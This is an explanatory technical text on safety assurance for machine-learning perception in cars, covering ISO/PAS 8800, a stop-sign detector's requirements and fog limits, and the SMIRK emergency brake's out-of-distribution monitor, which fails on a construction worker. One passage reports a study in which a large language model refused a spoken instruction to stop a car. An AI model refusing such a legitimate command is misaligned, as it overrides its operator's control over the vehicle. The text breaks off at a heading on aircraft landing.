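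Before a frame reaches the network, a preprocessing step evens out the lighting, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. It may also reject frames that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged sensor, and the car can then move to a safe state. The network therefore only has to process images of a certain minimum quality. However, someone has to decide how to count rejected frames. If preprocessing rejects one frame in ten and the network finds the sign in 95% of the rest, the car finds it in only 85.5% of all frames.

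The safety requirements start from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the system's architect can decide how many detections the car needs before it acts. The first requirement is therefore to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, a distance based on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road surface. A second requirement limits false detections, apparently to 1% of frames, though its wording is awkward. A third requires the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

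The percentage of frames in which a detector finds a sign is a poor guide to how many signs the car will stop at. A camera running at 30 frames per second records about 170 frames while the car covers 80 metres at 50 km/h. A detector that scores 95% on frames could be missing every frame of one sign in 20, and the car would run that sign. If the missed frames were spread evenly across all the signs, the car would stop every time. The first pattern is quite plausible, because a branch in front of a sign or fog around it affects most of the frames. A reviewer should therefore ask for the share of signs that the detector misses in every frame.

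The team then translates the safety requirements into a score it can use in training. Hawkins chooses mean average precision (mAP) and requires at least 0.90. mAP combines *precision*, the share of reported signs that are real, with *recall*, the share of real signs that the detector reports. A report counts as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

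A detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still break the original safety requirement, which allows it to miss at most 5% of stop signs. If it finds 90% of the signs without a single false alarm and never finds the other 10%, its average precision is 0.90, but it misses twice as many as allowed. Hawkins tells developers to justify that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, including the one expressed in metres, but does not show how, although this step most needs an example.

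### German pictures for British roads

Hawkins's car is meant for the United Kingdom, but the images come from Germany, about 52,000 of them in 43 classes of sign. The example sets five data requirements and explains how the team checks each one.

| Data requirement | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Accepts a different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution |
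| All signs are signs found on UK roads | Removes images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even a partly hidden one | Trains the labelling staff and checks random samples |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of images | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer speed-limit images |
| Images represent each viable combination of six conditions | Adds synthetic images where there are too few with heavy rain |

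The UK regulations define far more than 43 signs, so this collection lacks many British signs and cannot meet the balance requirement as written, even if the German signs are removed. The mismatch matters less for the stop sign, since both countries use a red octagon with the same word on it, but British signs usually stand on the left of the road and the streets behind them look different. For signs whose design varies, the Austrian and German experiment by Maletzky and colleagues showed how much a small change can reduce accuracy.

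Merging the wildlife warnings is reasonable if the car responds to all of them the same way. But the merged class can get a good score even if the detector misses the warning for one animal every time. The developers should keep the original labels so that they can check for this.

The team makes synthetic images by adding fog with simple mathematical models and glare and rain with generative AI, then checks a random sample for relevance and accuracy. A person can tell whether a picture looks like rain, but it is much harder to tell by eye whether artificial drops disturb the network in the same way as real ones. Skoglund and colleagues set a stricter condition, that developers validate the whole process that generates the data and establish how well it correlates with real data. For rain, developers could photograph the same signs on dry and wet days, add synthetic rain to the dry pictures,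 and compare the detector's scores on the synthetic and real rain.

Training starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, which saves time and computing. The team trains many candidates, keeps those that meet the requirements on internal test data, and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed and false signs. People who took no part in development then create a separate verification dataset. (AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety arguments about machine learning, also separates development, internal test and verification data.) The verification set also contains synthetic images. If both groups use the same formula for fog, the network may do well on the verification set because it has learned that formula, even though independent staff created the set.

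### 74,304 combinations and 52,000 images

The last requirement in the table is the most demanding. The 1,728 combinations of Hawkins's six conditions (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3) are for a single sign. For 43 classes of sign, the number is

1,728 × 43 = 74,304.

Even if each of the 52,000 images showed a different combination of sign and conditions, 30% of the combinations would have no image. The team sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, so the remaining 41,600 could cover at most 56% of the combinations.

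The requirement applies only to viable combinations, which reduces the number to cover. Suppose the team decides that the sun cannot dazzle the camera in the thickest fog or in the dark. That removes 648 combinations per sign and leaves 1,080, or 46,440 for 43 classes. If merging and removing signs reduces the number of classes to 30, the total falls to 32,400. Each exclusion needs a reason, though. Headlights can dazzle a camera at night, so a reviewer might reject the exclusion for darkness. Exclusions can also remove very few combinations. In a small example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), they remove only two of 36.

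Cameras collect thousands of pictures of speed limit signs in ordinary daylight and hardly any of a damaged stop sign in heavy rain, so 52,000 images, though now enough in theory, may still miss some combinations. One image per combination would also prove very little. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds the stop sign in at least 95% of frames for one combination, the team needs 59 independent images without a miss (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). For 1,080 combinations, that is 63,720 test images of stop signs alone.

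Pairwise coverage, a common compromise, requires every value of each condition to occur at least once with every value of every other condition. The test set must include an image with heavy rain and severe damage, and one with dense fog and a half-hidden sign, but the other conditions in those images can take any value. Hawkins's six conditions have 183 pairs of values. A single image covers 15 of them, and about 20 combinations can cover them all. At least 16 are necessary, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs and each image covers only one of those.

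Developers also have to decide how to include the type of sign in the test combinations. If they repeat the 20 combinations for all 43 classes, they need about 860 images. They may need only about 172 if they treat the sign as a seventh condition. Each sign then appears at least once in dense fog and at least once in heavy rain, but not necessarily in both together. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, also makes the point that the coverage guarantee depends on how testers divide the conditions into factors.

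The saving depends on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures result from interactions between only a few factors. Hawkins's example gives some reason to doubt this. The domain experts asked for images that combined fog, an obscured sign and low light, because all three together are hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems. Fog, obscuration and ambient light have 36 combinations, so a set of 20 images leaves out at least 16. Pairwise coverage could easily miss the one that worried the experts, so it makes sense to add their suggestions by hand, as Hawkins does.

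A test set with good coverage may still find few faults. *M$^3$-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, citing earlier evidence that covering more of a network's neurons does not always improve defect detection. For the stop-sign detector, pairwise coverage is a good way to spot a missing kind of image, but measuring performance in any one combination still requires 59 images.

### How a failing detector scores 95.04%

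Suppose that 4% of the frames in the test set contain dense fog. A detector misses every stop sign in those frames and finds 99% of the signs in the others. Its overall score is

0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 0% = 95.04%,

which meets the 95% requirement. The failures are not spread evenly over the year, either. On a foggy morning, a car that relied on this detector would drive through every stop sign on its route.

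Like Pai's failure probability, the detector's score depends on how often each input occurs. If dense fog made up 5% of the frames, the same detector would score 94.05% and fail. Developers choose the test set, so they can change whether the detector passes without changing the detector. Hawkins adds extreme conditions to the verification data, which is a good way to find weaknesses, but an average over such a set no longer estimates how often the car will miss a sign on the road. Developers need a score for each condition, and any overall figure should weight those scores by how often each condition occurs in the ODD.

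Hawkins's robustness requirement is meant to deal with this by requiring an mAP of 0.90 "over the features and ranges of variability" in the list of six conditions. On a strict reading, the detector has to reach 0.90 in dense fog as well as in clear air. But the wording does not clearly rule out pooling images from all the conditions and calculating one score. A safer version would require 0.90 separately for each grade of each condition.

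*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives an example of a requirement that limits the differences directly. The accuracy of software that checks whether a car is inside its ODD may deviate by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas or between dry and wet roads. A detector that scored 99% in clear air and zero in fog would fail such a requirement, but only if fog were one of the listed conditions. Checking the limit also takes a fair amount of data. With only 100 foggy images and an accuracy of 97%, the estimate is uncertain by more than three percentage points either way, so the test could not reliably detect a difference of two.

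### The haze limit and what should happen to it

Fog is a particular difficulty for the sensors on Hawkins's car, so the verification team tests it separately. The team uses DeepCert, a method by Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, to find how much of a disturbance a network can tolerate. Haze is simulated by blending each pixel *x* of a picture with a uniform fog colour *C*:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

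At a haze level of ε = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of colour. The original method uses a binary search between 0 and 1 to find the level at which the network first gets a given picture wrong. Hawkins reports that the selected model keeps the required mAP of 0.90 up to ε = 0.5.

This result leaves out information a vehicle engineer needs. The robustness requirement grades fog as none, low, medium or high, and Hawkins does not say which grade corresponds to 0.5. The test was meant to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example gives no measurement of how well drivers do. It is also uncertain whether the curve came from the stop-sign detector. The selected model is called "Model 3b", and the DeepCert paper has a network called 3B, which classifies small pictures of seven German speed-limit signs and does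 not locate signs in a street scene. Hawkins may have used the same label for a different network, but a reviewer should ask which one produced the curve.

A rough calculation turns the haze level into a distance. In uniform fog, the light that reaches a camera directly from an object falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light remains. At a haze level of 0.5, half the light remains. That happens at

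ln(0.5) / ln(0.05) = 0.23

of the visibility. To read a stop sign at 80 metres, the detector would therefore need visibility of about 350 metres. With visibility of 100 metres, it could read the sign only from 23 metres away. Real fog is patchier than this, and the formula gives near and far objects the same amount of haze, so these figures would need checking in real fog. They do suggest that the limit matters on ordinary foggy days.

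Under ISO/PAS 8800, the limit is a known insufficiency if the ODD includes thicker fog, because the detector then meets its requirement in only part of the input space. Hawkins includes the record of known insufficiencies among the work products but never fills one in. An entry could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement affected | mAP of at least 0.90 in every grade of fog |
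| Subdomain | Haze above 0.5, or visibility below roughly 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away |
| Evidence | Tests on images with synthetic haze |
| Still unknown | Performance in real fog, and in fog combined with rain or darkness |
| Possible effect | The car stops late or drives through a junction |

The developers of the encompassing system then have to choose a response. Skoglund and colleagues mention restricting the operating conditions, adding different sensors or algorithms, and building in redundancy. For the stop-sign detector, the simplest restriction would be stopping the service when visibility drops below 350 metres. A map of known stop signs could provide redundancy, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

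The car could also slow down, but only if it can measure the visibility. If visibility is 200 metres, the detector can read a sign at 46 metres, which is 58% of the original distance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance covered before braking grows in proportion to speed. The car would therefore have to slow to between 58% and 76% of its top speed, depending on how quickly it reacts.

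Paterson and colleagues suggest switching between networks. One of their networks was slightly more accurate on clear images (98.8% against 98.4%), but the other was more accurate once the haze level passed about 0.7. The AI team could also try to remove the weakness by training on more foggy images or using a different network. It would then have to repeat the tests and correct the entry.

Hawkins shows none of this. The example covers a single iteration and ends with verification, and its summary mentions only that the findings might lead to a renegotiation, for instance to limit operation to a certain level of fog. Readers learn how the team found the limit, but not how the car responds to it. The haze result would have been an ideal case for demonstrating the duty to report limits upward, which is one of the most useful in ISO/PAS 8800.

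The DeepCert experiments show how such a record could mislead. One speed-limit sign seemed almost immune to haze because both of the larger networks classified a completely blank picture as that sign, so adding haze pushed every picture of it towards the correct answer. Scoring each sign separately would have made this weakness look like a strength. The developers would have noticed it only by checking how often the networks reported that sign when it was not there.

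### After release

Clause 14 contains the steps from field data to redeployment that section 1 included in its seven-step process. In the clause, these steps come after planning, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument (the safety case for the AI system), technical safety measures and guidance for safe use.

The periodic re-evaluation matters because conditions change. If the fleet moves to a valley where 6% of frames contain dense fog instead of 4%, the detector from the earlier calculation drops from 95.04% to 93.06%. Field data should therefore include how often each condition occurs, as well as the misses. The misses are harder to collect because overlooking a stop sign doesn't trigger the car to save the images. To find them, developers could look for places where the map shows a stop sign but the detector reported none.

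Skoglund and colleagues say that when testing reveals an AI error, the developers should evaluate the risk, look for the root cause in the requirements, the data or the model's design, and then choose measures to prevent, detect or control the error. The same steps suit an error found in the field. If the detector misses signs in fog because the training set contained few foggy pictures, the developers can collect more. If the requirement never mentioned fog, they have to correct it first, or the next dataset may have the same gap.

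Many companies already retrain from field data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel", in which software picks out wrong predictions and labelling errors, people or tools correct the labels, and developers retrain and redeploy the model. Clause 14 adds the safety steps between retraining and deployment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* points out that any modified AI system needs re-approval before it goes back into operation. A company that retrained every week would need a new approval every week, which it could probably manage only if most of the tests ran automatically and the reviewer could concentrate on what had changed, including any condition in which the new version scored worse.

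As part of monitoring, a company may use an AI model on its own servers to search the fleet's recordings for missed signs. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of such models, even though they can affect safety indirectly, but developers can use the document as a reference. If the search model, like the detector, misses signs in fog, the company may wrongly conclude that its cars have no problem in fog.

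### Who sets the numbers

The 95%, the 80 metres and the 0.90 all come from Hawkins's example, not from ISO/PAS 8800. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for the document to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. The document concentrates instead on helping developers build an argument for each project. This is reasonable, because a detection rate that suits stop signs at 80 metres would be meaningless for an engine controller, and a fixed figure could lead companies to stop improving once they met it.

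Under ISO/PAS 8800, a weak safety argument can have the same structure as a strong one. A team that required 80% detection could produce the same documents as a team that required 95%. A reviewer can still check some firm requirements. Every test case needs pass/fail criteria, each data requirement must trace to a safety requirement, and the team must report known limits upward. Whether the criteria are strict enough depends on reasoning that begins with the whole vehicle.

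*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the specification falls short in this chain. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, those two standards do not provide this breakdown for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but can ask a person to take over. Hawkins's example has the same gap, because it refers to a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles without stating the number, so nobody can check whether 95% of frames is strict enough.

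Data requirements have a similar problem. Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance and propose turning the desired properties of a dataset into measurable requirements. The phrase "sufficiently representative" in Hawkins's first data requirement could be replaced with a minimum number of images for each grade of rain and fog. The developers would still have to choose the minimum, but a reviewer could ask why they chose 59 and not 20.

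The guidance is less detailed when a company buys its model from someone else. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of large language models to control a car. A carmaker has no say in how such a model is trained and usually cannot inspect the data, so it cannot show that the data meet its safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for "value alignment", meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and intentions, but covers it in only a few short sections. Feakins and colleagues tested four models on 30 spoken driving commands. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to answer. A stop-sign detector is a much easier case, though Hawkins's team also starts with a network trained for another vehicle and would have to account for what the network had learned there.

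### The planned ISO 8800 series

ISO is already replacing the 2024 document, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned two early projects to revise it as a two-part specification, one of them on 16 March. By then it had received a proposal for a series of full International Standards under the number 8800 instead.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* as new projects. Part 1 will define the vocabulary and concepts. Part 2 will contain the general requirements and the safety lifecycle, independent of any particular AI technology or application. Later parts can add detail for specific methods, such as machine learning, and for sample applications. Part 2 is therefore unlikely to specify how many foggy images a stop-sign detector needs.

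More worked examples may come from a separate project, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, listed by the German standards body DIN. The project began on 2 June 2026 and is due to become the technical report ISO/TR 25016. ISO's working group on safety and artificial intelligence is responsible for it. The report could usefully include a case in which the AI team reports a limit, the vehicle's developers change the car, and both teams test the result.

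## The SMIRK emergency brake and its check for unfamiliar images

The worked example for ISO/PAS 8800 ended before the stop-sign detector went into a car. SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians, covers every step from requirements to a tested system. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, images, test results and complete safety case, so outsiders can check the safety argument against the results. SMIRK has a runtime monitor that can stop the car from braking when something detected as a pedestrian looks too different from the training images.

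SMIRK runs only in a simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, forbids its use in real vehicles and assumes the developers have met ISO 26262 separately. Borg and colleagues report that the companies in the project were so wary of liability that the published material largely hides who contributed what.

### One pedestrian on a country road

The ODD is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a whole safety case, which still needed 34 items of evidence and argument.

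All the images come from the simulator, which has eight human figures and five basic shapes. Scripts ran 616 scenarios for each figure, varying its speed, direction and distance from the car, and 20 for each shape. The simulator labels every pixel itself, so there are no labelling mistakes. But apart from drifting clouds, nothing in the scene changes unless a script changes it.

The developers divided the figures and shapes among three data sets.

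| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This makes the test demanding, because every person in the verification data is new to the network. It also means that the network trained on three adults, none in work clothes. One of the project's data requirements is to include images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The full data set meets this requirement, but the training images do not.

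### The safety case and AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Engineers end each stage by building an argument from a template.

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements fall to the learned component. SMIRK has to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
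2. Requirements: they turn this into targets for the model, such as finding pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
3. Data: they argue that the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. Learning: they train the model, test it internally and justify their choices.
5. Verification: people who did not develop the model test it on data that played no part in training. One company led the development of SMIRK's model and engineers from another tested it.
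6. Deployment: they test the component inside the system, keep a log of its erroneous behaviour and argue that the system can cope with those errors.

A bad result at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. If the model fails verification in some conditions, they may need to get more data or reconsider the requirement.

The top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. AMLAS assumes that those requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to show that they are. SMIRK's 93% figure came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the project then checked it in simulation.

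In the hazard analysis, the team considered two ways SMIRK could cause harm. It can miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, but the team rated this hazard as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. It can also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. This too can be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team added the runtime monitor to prevent ghost braking.

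### From radar echo to brake

SMIRK makes its decision in the following steps.

1. The radar finds an object and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, the software fetches the latest camera frame.
2. A neural network called YOLOv5s looks for a pedestrian in the frame. It reports one only if its confidence is at least 0.448.
3. The software cuts out the part of the picture inside the detector's box and stretches it to a standard shape.
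4. An autoencoder, a second neural network, compresses this cut-out to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size, and then tries to rebuild the picture from them.
5. The software compares the rebuilt picture with the original. If they differ too much, it rejects the object and SMIRK does not brake.
6. If the object passes, a set of simple rules checks that it is physically plausible (pedestrians do not fly, for instance). SMIRK then brakes at full power.

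The autoencoder works as a monitor because it has to leave out almost everything. During training it learns which 1,024 numbers are most useful for rebuilding pictures like those in the training data. They are less useful for a pyramid, so the rebuilt pyramid comes out worse. The score is the mean squared error,

E = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is one of the *n* values in the original picture and x′ᵢ is the same value in the rebuilt one. SMIRK rejects the object if E exceeds 0.004. If the values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the full brightness range.

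The team first gave the autoencoder the entire frame. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object changed the score too little because most of the frame was background. Cropping the image to the object solved this problem. Because the monitor now checks the object's appearance, a complete system would probably need a separate check on the whole scene.

The team set the threshold using the validation images, a part of the development data that the network had not trained on. They chose a value at which the number of rejected images roughly equalled the number of images with unfamiliar objects. The only unfamiliar object in the development data was the cylinder, which appeared in 0.23% of the images, or about 64 of the 27,843 validation images. Matching the totals also does not guarantee that the monitor rejects the right images, because one that rejected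 54 cylinders and ten pedestrians would have the same total as one that rejected all 64 cylinders.

The scores for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped badly at close range, which Borg and colleagues attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. SMIRK therefore switches the monitor off for objects within 10 metres. At longer distances it applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that fails the check in one frame stays rejected for the rest of the encounter.

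### Test results

The table gives the results for the detector alone and with the monitor.

| Measure | Limit | Internal test, alone | Internal test, with monitor | Verification, alone | Verification, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
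| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections in both tests, and the monitor brought them well below the limit. The monitor rejected every sphere, cone, cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. Most of the remaining false detections in verification came from distant children whom the detector had found but enclosed in a poorly fitting box. SMIRK should brake for these children, so these detections are not cases of ghost braking.

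The result in the last row can be compared with two different limits. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame. That allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the published results use a limit of 3%. With the monitor on, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Without the monitor, it would have met both.

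The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it began to brake as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact.

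### When the monitor rejects a person

With the same threshold, the monitor removed far more correct detections in the verification test than in the internal test. In the internal test, it removed 431 false detections and 20 correct ones within 80 metres, so 96% of the detections it removed were false. In the verification test, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, so only 10% were false.

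The construction worker, the only man in the verification data, accounts for 2,546 of the extra misses, or 92%. The monitor rejected 3.8% of the correct detections of him, compared with 0.3% for the child and 0.02% for the businesswoman. His clothing is the likely reason, since the autoencoder had never reconstructed anything like it.

The construction worker is a pedestrian inside the ODD whom the training data did not cover. The detector found him in 99.9% of the frames that showed him, but the monitor failed to generalise, so adding it made SMIRK more dangerous for road workers. This does not show in the overall miss rate, which at 3.2% is still under the 7% limit. The log of erroneous behaviour covers hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's trouble at close range, but not the construction worker, who would be an obvious entry in a record of known insufficiencies.

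The system tests could easily miss this problem. The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians, or eight runs counting the randomised versions, and SMIRK braked for him every time. If the monitor wrongly rejected him in 4% of encounters, it would still have a 72% chance of accepting him in all eight runs.

The published figures also do not show how often SMIRK would fail to brake for him. They count frames, but under the "once an anomaly" rule a single rejected frame disables the brake for that person for the rest of the encounter. The 2,546 rejected frames could come from about 20 of his 616 scenarios or from hundreds.

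The safety case treats not braking as an acceptable response to a rejected image, because the driver remains in control. This is a weak argument for an emergency brake, which is mainly useful when the driver has not reacted. The argument would fail completely in a driverless car. After a rejection, such a car should slow down for an unidentified obstacle, because the radar has already detected something in the way. In a car with a driver, SMIRK could at least sound a warning or brake gently.

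### Other ways to score an unfamiliar image

Reconstruction error is one of several scores that developers use to detect OOD inputs. The main alternatives are computed from the network that does the actual task.

- *Softmax confidence* is the highest of the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its possible answers. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, but networks are often confident about inputs unlike anything they trained on.
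- *Energy* uses the raw scores from which the classifier calculates those probabilities. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same 88% confidence as 12 and 10, but the second pair has a much lower energy, which indicates a more familiar input.
- *Distance in feature space* measures how far the network's internal description of an input lies from its descriptions of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how widely the training data normally spread in each direction, while nearest-neighbour methods simply measure the distance to the closest training examples.

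In one comparison in the review by Hodge and colleagues, none of the tested scores was best on every data set and model, although softmax confidence, the simplest, did best overall. They also note that reconstruction error, the score SMIRK uses, is less accurate for inputs near the boundary of the training data. Combining it with a Mahalanobis distance calculated from the autoencoder's compressed representation can help.

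Some of SMIRK's developers later tested the Mahalanobis distance on real photographs. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used three networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. For each of 19 classes, they calculated the average output and its spread over up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. They then rejected any pixel whose output was too far from the average for its predicted class. The networks had trained on Cityscapes, a set of German city scenes, and the test images also came from other parts of Germany, the United States and Israel.

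Rejecting the distant pixels greatly reduced the error rate, even on the unfamiliar data sets, but left more of each picture without a label. As an example of a safety requirement, Henriksson and colleagues suggest an error of at most 15% with labels on at least half of the pixels. In practice, this would need a further condition, because a pedestrian 50 metres away fills a tiny part of the picture, and a monitor could reject every pixel of that person while keeping far more than half of the pixels overall.

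### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. In a million frames, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar frames. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

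95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2%. At ten frames per second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only about one familiar frame in 10,500.

This problem can be easy to miss in a test set. About 3% of the frames in SMIRK's verification data contain no pedestrian, because the team deliberately included scenes with shapes. If 3% of frames were unfamiliar, 37% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. To judge how far to trust an alarm on the road, developers need to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs occur there, and they will seldom have a good estimate for rare objects.

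SMIRK avoids many false alarms by running the monitor only after the radar has found an object on a collision course and the detector has classified it as a pedestrian. Few cases reach this stage, and a larger share of them should be detector mistakes than among ordinary frames. A monitor that checks every frame of a journey and stops the car at each alarm would cause many more needless stops for each mistake it catches.

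### Using several frames

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If it raises an alarm only when it flags at least four of five consecutive frames, and its errors in different frames are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.003%, and the chance of catching an object that stays in view rises from 95% to 97.7%. If one five-frame sequence in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar, about 77% of the alarms are now correct. However, waiting delays the alarm. Five frames take half a second at SMIRK's frame rate, and a car at 70 km/h covers almost 10 metres in that time.

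Fisher's method, which Hodge and colleagues mention for data that arrive over time, also uses evidence too weak to raise an alarm by itself. For each frame, the monitor calculates the probability *p* that a familiar input would look at least this strange. It then adds up the logarithms:

T = −2 · Σ ln pᵢ.

Five frames with *p* = 0.1 give T = 23. Independent familiar frames would reach a value that high only about 1% of the time, so five mildly odd frames can together be fairly strong evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

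Both calculations assume that frames are independent, but consecutive frames are far from independent. A construction worker, for example, wears the same jacket in all five frames. If the jacket alone causes the alarm, checking the other four frames does not lower the false alarm rate for him.

SMIRK's results show how large the effect can be. In verification with the monitor on, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 1.9% of the frames within 80 metres. If these misses had been independent, about 0.34% of the five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The measured share was 2.3%, almost seven times as high. (If the testers applied the "once an anomaly" rule to these frames, it will have lengthened the runs of misses.)

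Under that rule, the monitor permanently rejects an object after one bad frame, without waiting for more evidence. This suits a traffic cone, which SMIRK should not brake for even if it looks like a person in one frame out of ten. But each frame of a real pedestrian is another chance to reject them by mistake. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 5% of frames, the monitor would wrongly reject 64% of pedestrians within two seconds.

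### How far a safety case can rely on OOD detection

Hodge and colleagues argue that, because a safety case holds only inside the ODD, there must be a way to detect when the car has left it. They also recommend using OOD detection before release, both to find where the training data is sparse and as one criterion for deciding whether the software is ready. False alarms do less harm at that stage because they take up some of an engineer's time rather than making the car brake.

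They also warn in their review that some researchers equate "in distribution" with "safe" and treat their detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. They add that detectors have more trouble with inputs that closely resemble the training data than with obviously strange ones, and that results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. SMIRK's tests are open to this objection because a cube on an empty road is an easy case, and the team did not try a mannequin or a life-sized picture of a person on a billboard.

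Another objection is that a monitor may react to differences irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues repeat the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but a typical network becomes much less certain there. Similarly, the construction worker's clothes don't affect whether the car should brake. Too many such alarms slow a system down and lead its operators to ignore them.

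Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, try to make such judgements depend on the circumstances. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect an obstacle, and use a fault tree to trace it back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain, lighting and speed. They convert the tree into a Bayesian network that also accounts for how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios and how uncertain the detector's outputs are. To estimate that uncertainty, they run the detector repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions and the network calculates how much confidence to place in the detector.

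Knowing the conditions could also make OOD alarms more useful. Suppose that in thick fog one frame in 100 is unfamiliar, instead of one in 10,000. For the monitor in the earlier calculation, 16% of alarms would then be correct instead of 0.2%, and the car could reasonably respond more strongly to them.

The method is still a proof of concept, and experts supply most of the initial probabilities. Developers can refine the limits of the ODD with rules learned from simulations, but one rule in the published example is strange. In heavy rain, at more than 57 km/h and with certain lighting, it places visibility below 2,615 metres inside the ODD and better visibility outside it. The rule probably reflects an accident of the simulated data, and an engineer should check such rules before a car uses them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's method can also include only conditions that somebody has listed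 and that the car can measure. A list of weather, lighting and speeds would not have warned SMIRK's developers about the construction worker.

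## Runtime monitoring for vision-based aircraft landing

In vision-based landing, an aircraft calculates its position from a camera image of the runway. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three stages. A neural network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry turns the corners into the aircraft's position and orientation. If the box is in the wrong place, the later stages don't get the right pixels. Cappi and colleagues have in mind a future airliner with a single pilot, who may be too busy in the last minutes of a flight to do everything two pilots do now.

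### Why a trained network is hard to certify

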